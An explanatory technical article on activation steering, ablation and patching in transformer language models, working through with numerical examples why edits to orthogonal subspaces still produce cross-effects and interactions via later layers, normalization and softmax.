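# Why edits to separate activation subspaces have entangled effects in neural networks

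## What it means to edit separate subspaces

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers, which researchers can change partway through a run to see how the output changes. Some do this to alter a model's behaviour without retraining it, such as by making it more concise or more likely to refuse harmful requests. Others do it to study how the model works. If changing one part of the internal state changes the answer, that is evidence that the model was using that part.

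People often want to make two such edits at once, or to make one edit without changing any other behaviour. To try to keep the effects separate, they can confine each edit to its own part of the internal state. Each edit can still change the behaviour the other targets, because of what happens to the internal state after the edit.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, though only from earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result to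 it:

after attention = h + Attention(h and earlier positions)

after the MLP = after attention + MLP(after attention)

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers communicate by adding to it ("writing") and taking their input from it ("reading"). An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

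After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens were possible and their scores were 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

An edit changes the vector at a chosen layer and at one or more token positions, and the run then continues. Earlier layers have already finished, so the edit cannot affect them. Every later layer works from the edited vector, and attention carries the change to later token positions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) edited Google's Gemma-3-4B at layer 16 of 34, with about half the network still to run.

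### The edits themselves

Steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction v:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit. With h = (3, 2), v = (1, 0) and α = 4, adding αv to h gives (7, 2). *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually find v by a difference in means. They run the model on prompts that express a trait and on prompts that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are (5, 1) and (2, 1), the difference is (3, 0), which points along the first axis.

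Directional ablation removes a direction instead. For v of unit length,

h' = h − vvᵀh

Here vᵀh is the dot product of v and h (multiply matching entries and add them up), and it measures how far h extends along v. If h = (3, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then vᵀh = 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4. Subtracting 3.4 times v from h leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose dot product with v is zero. The edit removed only one direction, but it changed both entries of h.

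Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes whatever component each activation has along the direction, which may be large on one prompt and almost zero on another. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it as evidence on whether it is necessary. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, follow the common practice of ablating at all layers but adding or subtracting at only one.

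Subspace projection ablates several directions at once. It computes h' = h − BBᵀh, where the columns of the matrix B are k mutually orthogonal unit vectors. If h = (3, 2, 5) and the subspace consists of the first two axes, the result is (0, 0, 5). In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) multiply BBᵀh by a strength α, so α = ½ would give (1.5, 1, 5).

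Activation patching takes its new values from another run of the same model. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on each and records the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference. In numbers: if the Colosseum activation is (3, 2, 5) and the Eiffel Tower activation is (7, 1, 4), a full patch simply gives (7, 1, 4). A patch can also be confined to a direction v, by

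h' = h + vvᵀ(h_source − h)

and with v = (1, 0, 0) this gives (7, 2, 5). Many experiments pair a "clean" prompt, on which the model behaves as usual, with a "corrupted" variant. Copying corrupted values into the clean run is noising, and copying clean values into the corrupted run is denoising, in the usage of Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

### When two edits count as separate

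"Non-overlapping" can mean at least four things, and they are not equally strong.

Edits to different neurons in the same MLP layer can still change the residual stream along overlapping directions. Each neuron's activity is a separate number, so switching off neuron 1 does not affect neuron 2. But as *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out, each neuron adds to the residual stream a fixed vector multiplied by its activity, and these vectors can point in any direction. If neuron 1 writes along (1, 0) and neuron 2 along (0.6, 0.8), switching off either one changes the stream's first coordinate. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, so some overlap between the neurons' vectors is unavoidable.

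The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs. Researchers therefore describe edits to the stream by directions and subspaces. The weakest requirement for two subspaces to be separate is that they share only the zero vector. The lines from the origin through (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) satisfy this, but a step of length 1 along the second line still moves the first coordinate by 0.6. Orthogonality is a much stricter requirement, under which every vector in one subspace is at right angles to every vector in the other.

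Finally, two edits may act on different components, such as two attention heads. The heads in an attention layer work in parallel and have separate weights, but they all add their outputs to the same stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head uses a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and that heads "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact". But a whole model has too many heads for all of them to do this. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has a 768-dimensional stream and 144 heads of 64 dimensions each. Only 12 such subspaces fit in the stream at right angles to one another, so the other 132 heads have to share dimensions with them.

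Principal angles give a finer measure of how separate two subspaces are than a yes or no. Two lines have one principal angle, and two k-dimensional subspaces have k. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only over vectors orthogonal to those already chosen in their own subspace. The angles can be computed without a search. If the columns of U and U' are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀU' are the cosines of the principal angles.

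The principal angles between two subspaces are all greater than 0° if the subspaces share only the zero vector, and all 90° if they are orthogonal. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), which uses principal angles to compare what two robots can sense, gives a three-dimensional example. One plane contains the first and second axes, and the other contains the first axis and the vector (0, ½, √3/2). The singular values are 1 and ½, so the angles are 0° and 60°. The planes share a line and are tilted 60° from each other around it.

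Sharma and colleagues average the squared cosines to get a single score, which is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The score for the two planes is (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625.

Any such score should be compared with the score expected by chance. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space score k/d on average, which for two heads in GPT-2 small is 64/768, or about 0.08. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that heads with the same known function tend to overlap more than other heads. Their measure ranked a same-function pair above another pair roughly 81% of the time. The chance level is much lower when the subspaces have few dimensions and the model is large. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a chance level of 0.00078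 for four dimensions out of 5,120, and a measured overlap of 0.513 between subspaces that capture a model's persona in different subject areas. In that model, an overlap of 0.05 would be more than sixty times the chance level, even though it would look negligible on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What orthogonality guarantees

Suppose v and r are unit vectors for two behaviours, and rᵀv = 0. Removing v from the activation leaves the coordinate along r as it was:

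rᵀ(h − vvᵀh) = rᵀh − (rᵀv)(vᵀh) = rᵀh

If h = (3, 2), v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), ablating v gives (0, 2) and leaves the coordinate along r at 2. Steering along v doesn't change that coordinate either, since rᵀ(h + αv) = rᵀh for any α. Two orthogonal edits at the same layer also give the same result in either order.

If the directions are not orthogonal, the middle term remains. Directions taken directly from data often overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the directions for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. Steering by α along the casual direction therefore moves the activation by 0.46α along the empathetic one, even before later layers process it. Replacing r with r − (rᵀv)v and rescaling it to unit length removes the overlap at that layer.

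That is the whole of the guarantee. It concerns one vector at one layer. The next layer computes some function f of the edited activation h' and adds it to the stream, so the coordinate along r becomes

rᵀh' + rᵀf(h')

If directions v and r are orthogonal, an edit along v doesn't change the activation's component along r at that layer, but it can change that component in later layers. Suppose v is the first coordinate direction, r is the second, and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second. That layer maps the unedited activation (3, 2) to (3, 5). Setting the first coordinate to 0 gives (0, 2), which the layer leaves unchanged. The edited and unedited activations have the same component along r before the layer, but differ by 3 along r after it. The condition rᵀv = 0 involves only the two directions and not the model's weights, so we can't use it to infer what the next layer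 does.

Ablating v again at every layer does not help, because it keeps v out of the residual stream but does not prevent changes along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed such changes in a real model, where ablating either of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

### Two meanings of "entangled"

People who call two edits entangled may have either of two things in mind, and an experiment that detects one can miss the other.

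A cross-effect is a change in behaviour B caused by an edit meant only for behaviour A. Measuring it requires scoring B in two runs, one with A's edit and one without. Ong and colleagues use the term in this sense for steering, and call the change in A the self-effect. They give the example of a model that seems less expert when steered to be concise. Cross-effects have a direction, so A's edit may change B a lot while B's edit hardly changes A.

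An interaction is the part of two edits' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. It takes four runs. If Y is the score of interest,

interaction = Y(both edits) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

Say the score is 10 with no edit, 7 with A's edit and 8 with B's. If the effects add, both edits together give 5 and the interaction is zero. If they give 2, the interaction is −3. The interaction is also equal to the effect of B's edit with A's in place, minus the effect of B's edit alone. Swapping A and B doesn't change the result, so an interaction, unlike a cross-effect, has no direction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use a four-run difference of the same form to analyse patching.

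Cross-effects and interactions can occur separately. In the additive case above, if Y measures behaviour B, A's edit has a cross-effect of −3 but there is no interaction. If two components can each perform the same function, removing either one may leave the score at 10 while removing both drops it to 0. Testing the edits one at a time would suggest that both are harmless.

An interaction also depends on the scale used for the score. Suppose a model answers yes or no with even odds, and each edit adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes". Together the edits add 4, so the interaction is zero on the log-odds scale. The probability of "yes" is 50% with no edits, 88% with either edit alone, and 98% with both, so the same formula applied to probabilities gives an interaction of about −28 percentage points.

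## Linear mixing and nonlinear interaction

A cross-effect, in which A's edit changes B's score, can arise even when the later layers are linear, but an interaction requires a nonlinearity. To see why, let F(h) be the score for behaviour B when the activation at the edited layer is h. F includes everything the model computes from that layer on, plus the final measurement, such as the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The prompt and the activations at other token positions stay fixed.

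### The direction that matters for a cross-effect

If a is a small edit, then

F(h + a) − F(h) ≈ gᵀa

where g is the gradient of F at h. Each entry of g is the rate at which B's score rises as the matching entry of h rises, so g is B's sensitivity direction. If g = (2, 0, −1), the edit a = (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) changes the score by 0.2 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.1. The largest entry of the edit contributes nothing, because the score does not depend on it.

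So A's edit has no first-order effect on B when a is orthogonal to g. Researchers who want to keep two edits separate often check instead whether a is orthogonal to b, the edit meant for B. The two checks are equivalent only when b is parallel to g.

A small example shows the difference. Take an activation with two entries, and a later layer that adds half of each entry to the other. Together with the running total, this amounts to multiplying the activation by the matrix

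[[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

Let the first entry of the result be the score for A and the second the score for B.

| Edit | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| both of the above | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.75 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.75 |

The edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet each has a cross-effect half as large as its intended effect. B's sensitivity direction is the second row of the matrix, (0.5, 1), and its dot product with (1, 0) is 0.5. The last two edits have no cross-effect because each is orthogonal to the other behaviour's sensitivity direction, even though their cosine with each other is −0.8. Screening pairs of edits by cosine would therefore wrongly keep the first pair and reject the second.

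How badly the usual check can fail depends on the angle θ between b and g. Among edits orthogonal to b and of the same length, the worst has a cross-effect tan θ times as large as b's own effect. In the example, θ is about 27°, so the cross-effect can be half as large as b's own effect even though the cosine between b and g is 0.89. Most directions orthogonal to b would have a much smaller effect, typically about 1/64 of the worst case for a random one in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. But steering directions are not random. Researchers pick them because they correlate with differences in behaviour, and such a direction need not be the one to which later layers respond.

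Mixing also builds up with depth. Two layers like the one above turn (1, 0) into (1.25, 1), and three turn it into (1.75, 1.625). The cross-effect is therefore 50% of the intended effect after one layer, 80% after two, and 93% after three. The only linear maps that preserve every right angle are rotations and reflections, with or without uniform rescaling, and even those can produce cross-effects. A 30° rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.87, 0.5), which again adds 0.5 to B's score.

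For small edits, real nonlinear layers act like a matrix, the Jacobian J. If w is the gradient of the score with respect to the final activation, the chain rule gives g = Jᵀw, which one backward pass computes. J varies with the activations, so g is specific to one prompt and one token position.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. The experiment used a steering vector for one behaviour, with its component along the direction for a second behaviour removed at every layer. The altered vector still produced the first behaviour and could still induce the second, so overlap between the two directions cannot fully explain the cross-effect.

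No measure of similarity between a and b can account for cross-effects that differ in the two directions. If the matrix is instead [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]], A's edit changes B by 0.5, but B's edit does not change A. As Ong and colleagues point out, similarity is symmetric, so it cannot account for both numbers.

### What makes two edits interact

In the table, the two edits together change the scores by exactly the sum of their separate changes. Every linear map behaves this way, so its interactions are zero however large its cross-effects are. For a general F, the four-run formula for the interaction becomes

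F(h + a + b) − F(h + a) − F(h + b) + F(h)

The four activations are the corners of a parallelogram. To find what the interaction depends on, turn up the two edits gradually. Let s and t be their strengths, running from 0 to 1, and let

u(s, t) = F(h + sa + tb)

Then the interaction is

[u(1, 1) − u(0, 1)] − [u(1, 0) − u(0, 0)]

which is the effect of a with b fully on, minus the effect of a with b off. For any fixed t, the effect of a is the integral of ∂u/∂s as s goes from 0 to 1. The difference between that effect at t = 1 and at t = 0 is in turn an integral over t, so

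interaction = ∫∫ (∂²u/∂s∂t) ds dt

By the chain rule, the second derivative inside the integral is aᵀHb, where H is the Hessian of F at h + sa + tb. The vectors a and b are the same all over the parallelogram, so they come out of the integral:

interaction = aᵀH̄b

Here H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this for activation patching, where a is the change in one component's output and b is the change in everything that bypasses the component. The proof relies only on a and b being vectors added to the stream, so it also applies to any two edits that add fixed vectors at the same place.

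Orthogonal edits a and b can still interact, because their interaction is aᵀH̄b rather than the dot product aᵀb. For example, F = h₁h₂ has the Hessian [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Starting from h = 0, the orthogonal edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) each leave F at 0, but together they raise it to 1, so their interaction is 1. Orthogonality guarantees zero interaction only if H̄ is a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is for F = h₁² + h₂². That would mean the network's scores curve equally in all directions, which we have no reason to expect in a trained network.

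From the same formula, Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive a bound:

|interaction| ≤ ‖a‖ ‖b‖ max ‖H‖

The maximum is over the parallelogram, and ‖H‖ is the largest second derivative, in absolute value, along any direction of unit length. Finding this maximum in a large model would be hard, so the bound is mainly useful for showing how the interaction scales with the strength of the edits. If the edits are weak enough that H barely changes between the corners, cutting both to a tenth of their strength cuts a cross-effect to a tenth but an interaction to a hundredth. An experiment with weak edits could easily detect the cross-effect and miss the interaction. If only one edit changes in strength, the interaction should grow in proportion to it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues observed roughly this when they gradually patched single attention heads in GPT-2 small.

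The interaction must be zero if either a or b is zero, or if F is additively separable over the parallelogram, meaning that it equals a function of s plus a function of t. Affine functions (a linear function plus a constant) are additively separable, but so are some very nonlinear functions. For example, if F = h₁² + h₂⁴, edits along the two axes never interact, because each goes through its own nonlinearity and the results add. The interaction can also be zero when neither condition holds, because positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another.

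The formula with H̄ requires second derivatives, which current transformers have: Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that softmax, the normalisation layers and the usual activation functions are all smooth. The older activation function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, has a kink at zero. It makes a good example all the same. Let

F(h) = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)

and start at h = 0. The edit (1, 0) brings the input of the ReLU from −1.5 to −0.5, so the output stays at 0. So does the edit (0, 1). With both edits the input is 0.5 and so is the output. The interaction is 0.5, although neither edit does anything by itself.

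Both the gradient and the Hessian are zero at h = 0, so a researcher who looked only there would predict no cross-effect and no interaction. All the curvature is on the line h₁ + h₂ = 1.5, which cuts across a corner of the square formed by the edits. If we smooth the kink slightly, the Hessian becomes very large in a narrow band along that line and stays near zero elsewhere, and its average over the square again gives an interaction of about 0.5. This is why the formula averages the Hessian over the whole parallelogram.

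Whether two edits interact also depends on the starting activation, so the same pair can interact on one prompt and simply add up on another. At h = (1, 1), the ReLU is already on. The output is 0.5 with no edit, 1.5 with either edit alone, and 2.5 with both, so each edit adds 1 and the interaction is zero.

Ordinary orthogonality removes one source of interaction between ablations. In the formula, a and b are fixed vectors, but the amount that ablation subtracts depends on the activation. If two directions overlap, ablating the first changes how much the second ablation subtracts, which produces an interaction even in a linear network. If the directions are orthogonal and ablated at the same layer, the total change is the sum of the two separate changes, and any interaction must come from later layers.

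### Orthogonal under which inner product?

The ordinary dot product is only one way to define a right angle. Any symmetric positive definite matrix K gives another inner product, xᵀKy. With

K = [[1.25, 1], [1, 1.25]]

the inner product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, so under K they are not orthogonal. This K is the matrix of the earlier example multiplied by its own transpose, and xᵀKy is the ordinary dot product of x and y after that layer has mixed them. So even someone who uses only dot products has to decide at which layer to take them.

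Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product under which orthogonality has a meaning for the output. They worked at the end of the network, where the model scores each token y by the dot product λᵀγ(y) of the final activation λ and the token's unembedding vector γ(y).

Training does not determine the angles between these vectors, because the training objective depends only on the probabilities. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the dot products λᵀγ unchanged, and therefore every probability, but it can change the angles among the γ vectors a lot. For example, A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] maps the orthogonal pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart.

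The ordinary dot product may still be better than an arbitrary choice in practice. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue from a simplified model of next-token prediction that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the ordinary sense. This tendency of the training method guarantees nothing about any particular pair of edits.

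Park, Choe and Veitch instead start from meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English versus French and male versus female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not, since a word cannot be both French and Russian. Each concept has a direction among the unembedding vectors, which they estimate by averaging differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. They propose

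⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, with every token counted equally.

This formula assumes that a causal inner product exists and that there are as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions (4,096 in the model tested). It also assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value on one concept is uncorrelated with the value on a separable one. For example, knowing that a word is French must not help predict its gender. These assumptions still leave one free number per dimension. The paper gives no principle for choosing these numbers and uses the simplest option.

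The inner product also tells them how to edit. To change concept W, they add a multiple of

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W

to the final activation, where γ_W is the concept's unembedding direction. They prove that the ordinary dot product of λ_W with γ_Z is zero for every separable concept Z. Now, the log-odds of "King" over "king" is λᵀ(γ("King") − γ("king")), so the sensitivity direction for capitalisation is just its unembedding direction. The causal inner product therefore leads back to the condition gᵀa = 0, with A's edit orthogonal to B's sensitivity direction. The two-entry example works the same way. If the unembedding directions for A and B are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and the covariance is the matrix K above, then multiplying A's direction by K⁻¹ gives (1.33, −0.67), which is parallel to the edit (1, −0.5) that had no cross-effect.

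The experiments used LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, mostly grammatical ones such as singular versus plural. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the proposed inner product. On prompts where "king" was the expected next word, adding the male-to-female edit raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the log-odds of "King" over "king". On "Long live the", the strongest edit made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The ordinary dot product also did fairly well on LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers, but not on Google's Gemma-2B.

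*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges this work by arguing that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal, so finding that separable concepts are too is weak evidence that the inner product captures meaning. The editing experiments are better evidence because high dimensionality alone does not guarantee their success, though they cover only a modest set of words and the last layer.

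A single inner product also cannot suit every prompt if edits are judged by their effect on probabilities. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about steering with probes. A probe is a vector β whose dot product with the activation gives the log-odds that a concept is present, so β is a sensitivity direction. Many researchers steer by adding β to the activation, which treats a sensitivity direction as an edit. In the two-entry example, adding B's sensitivity direction (0.5, 1) raises B's score by 1.25 and A's by 1, whereas adding (−0.5, 1) would have changed only B's score.

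Their alternative, dual steering, picks the final activation whose predictions differ least from the original ones, among all those that give the probe a chosen value. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs to third-person forms on a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding the probe vector moved a good deal of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Their theorem guarantees the smallest possible disturbance, which may still not be zero.

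For a small step, dual steering amounts to adding C⁻¹β, where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. This is the formula for λ_W except for the probability weighting, which makes the inner product depend on the prompt. C also determines how edits interact. A token's log-probability is λᵀγ(y) minus a normalising term whose Hessian is C, so two small edits a and b to the final activation interact by about −aᵀCb in the log-probability of any token. This interaction vanishes if a and b are orthogonal under C. Edits at the final activation never interact in the log-odds between two tokens, whatever their angle, because the normalising term cancels.

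Researchers usually edit many layers earlier. There, as *FishBack* (2026) explains, the matrix that matters is

G = JᵀCJ

where J is the Jacobian from the edited activation to the final one. At the last layer J is the identity, and G reduces to C. Anywhere else, G depends on how the remaining layers transform the edit.

### How much of an edit reaches the output

The matrix G is very uneven when measured. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) computed its effects at five depths in each of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They wanted to find out why a direction that represents a concept often fails to steer the model towards it. They used 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, they had GPT-4.1 mini complete 304 sentence openings twice, once expressing the concept and once neutrally. The score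 was the total probability that the tested model gave to tokens that appeared only in the completions expressing the concept.

Let r be a list with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token, and let Jv now stand for the change that a small edit v makes to the token scores. The first-order change in the concept's probability is the covariance of r and Jv across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. A covariance is a product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

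change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how much the edit changes the relative scores of candidate tokens. An edit that raises every token's score equally has zero capacity, because softmax cancels a common shift. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. It is highest when q is one half and falls towards zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Alignment is whether the edit raises the scores of the concept's tokens or of other tokens.

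Suppose there are only two tokens and an edit raises the score of one of them by 0.2. If that token starts with a probability of 50%, then capacity is 0.1, responsiveness is 0.5 and alignment is 1, so the predicted rise in its probability is 5 percentage points. If it starts at 1%, capacity drops to 0.02 and responsiveness to 0.1, so the predicted rise is only 0.2 points.

To test whether capacity measures what it should, the researchers pushed activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and compared the KL divergence that G predicts with the one they observed. The two agreed closely. They then asked over how many directions the sensitivity in G is spread. Their measure, the participation ratio, is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. Three equal eigenvalues give 3, while eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The medians came to between 23 and 47, or roughly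 1% of the residual stream:

| Model | Median effective dimensions | Steering gain from restricted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.3 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 17% |

The participation ratio was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late layers. It measures concentration and isn't a strict count, so the remaining directions still have a small effect. Difference-in-means directions had 90% more capacity than random directions, and linear-probe directions had 38% more.

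Two edits that each change the output much must both have a component in the same small set of sensitive directions. As a rough guide, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions but 0.18 in 30 dimensions. Edits that look orthogonal in the full stream can therefore overlap far more in the part that affects the output.

Context also affected the other factors. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that an edit added went to tokens that were among the most likely 2.5% before the edit. Random directions showed the same pattern, so this limit seems to come mostly from the prompt. To study alignment, the researchers computed the direction that best promoted a concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost orthogonal, and even in late layers their cosine similarity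 stayed below 0.2 in most models. A direction computed in another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the local one.

One example uses the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and a direction that promotes "green". The last token had the highest capacity of any position, but the direction's alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven tokens earlier. Editing at "green" had 3.2 times the first-order effect of editing at the last token.

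The researchers then applied actual edits in 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the cases by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each in their top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. When alignment was low, the edit could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

Shafran and Geva studied the effect of an edit on its own concept, but the formula also applies to cross-effects, with v as A's edit and r as the tokens of B. It then predicts that A's edit will change B most on prompts where B is neither very unlikely nor almost certain. It also implies that the sensitivity direction g varies across prompts, so an edit orthogonal to g on one prompt will generally not be orthogonal to it on another. An average cross-effect near zero could hide increases on some prompts and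 decreases on others.

To apply the results, they trained linear probes restricted to the 128 directions that were most sensitive on average over the training examples. These raised the median steering score by 17% to 118% compared with ordinary probes, as the table shows, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The score combined another language model's ratings of how clearly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Ordinary probes are a weak baseline, though, and the restricted probes often did only about as well as a plain difference in means. The experiment also did not measure other behaviours. Restricting every edit to the directions that affect the output most should make each edit stronger, but it leaves less room to keep the edits separate.

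## Where a transformer mixes separate edits

The Jacobian and the Hessian combine the effects of all the operations between an edit and the output, so we can't tell from them which operations mix edits. The mixing happens in the normalization, attention and MLP computations within each layer, and in the final softmax. Adding a layer's output to the residual stream does not mix edits, because it leaves everything already in the stream unchanged.

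### Normalization

Attention and the MLPs do not read the residual stream directly. In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, as *Angular Steering* (2025) notes, each of them reads a copy that has first gone through RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a standard size:

N(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

Here d is the number of entries, γ is a learned multiplier for each entry, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average entry first.) The divisor depends on the length of the whole vector, so a change to any entry rescales all the others.

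If h = (3, 4) and we ignore γ and ε, the length is 5, the divisor is 5/√2 ≈ 3.54, and the result is (0.849, 1.131). If we then set the first entry of h to zero, the divisor drops to 2.83 and the result is (0, 1.414). The second entry of the stream is still 4, but the next layer receives a value 25% larger than before.

If the ablated direction has a cosine of c with h, ablating it multiplies the rest of the vector by 1/√(1 − c²). In the example c is 0.6, which gives the 25% growth. A cosine of 0.1 gives 0.5%, and a cosine of 0.01 gives 0.005%. Steering at right angles to h with an edit a tenth as long as h shrinks the other components by about 0.5%. The effect is larger if the steering vector points partly along h, because the length then changes in proportion to the edit's strength rather than to its square.

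So an edit causes little mixing of this kind when it is small relative to the activation's length, which the raw strength α alone does not determine. Activations are longer in larger models, which is why *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. *Angular Steering* reports that activations also tend to get longer from layer to layer, so the same steering vector is smaller relative to the activation late in the network. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that additive steering lengthened activations only mildly at low and moderate strengths, but more at high ones.

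When an edit is very strong, normalization shrinks everything else in the activation toward zero. Adding 100 to the first entry of (3, 4) shrinks the normalized second entry from 1.131 to 0.055. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that when a transformer is steered at every position, its token scores approach those it would give to the normalized steering vector alone as the steering strength α grows without limit. In that limit, neither the prompt nor a second edit of fixed size affects the scores.

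Normalization also makes edits interact. If h = (3, 4, 12), setting the first entry to zero raises the normalized third entry by 0.044, and setting the second to zero raises it by 0.082. Setting both to zero raises it by 0.133, which is 0.007 more than the sum. In this example, the interaction is much smaller than the effect of either edit alone on the third entry.

Some models appear to rely on this mechanism. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that write strongly into directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions. These neurons lengthen the stream, which shrinks all the token scores together and makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top choice. Checking only for overlap with the directions that raise token scores would miss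 this effect. The researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its average, once letting the final LayerNorm's divisor change and once holding it fixed. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect for six of these neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The same kind of neuron turned up in other models, including LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters.

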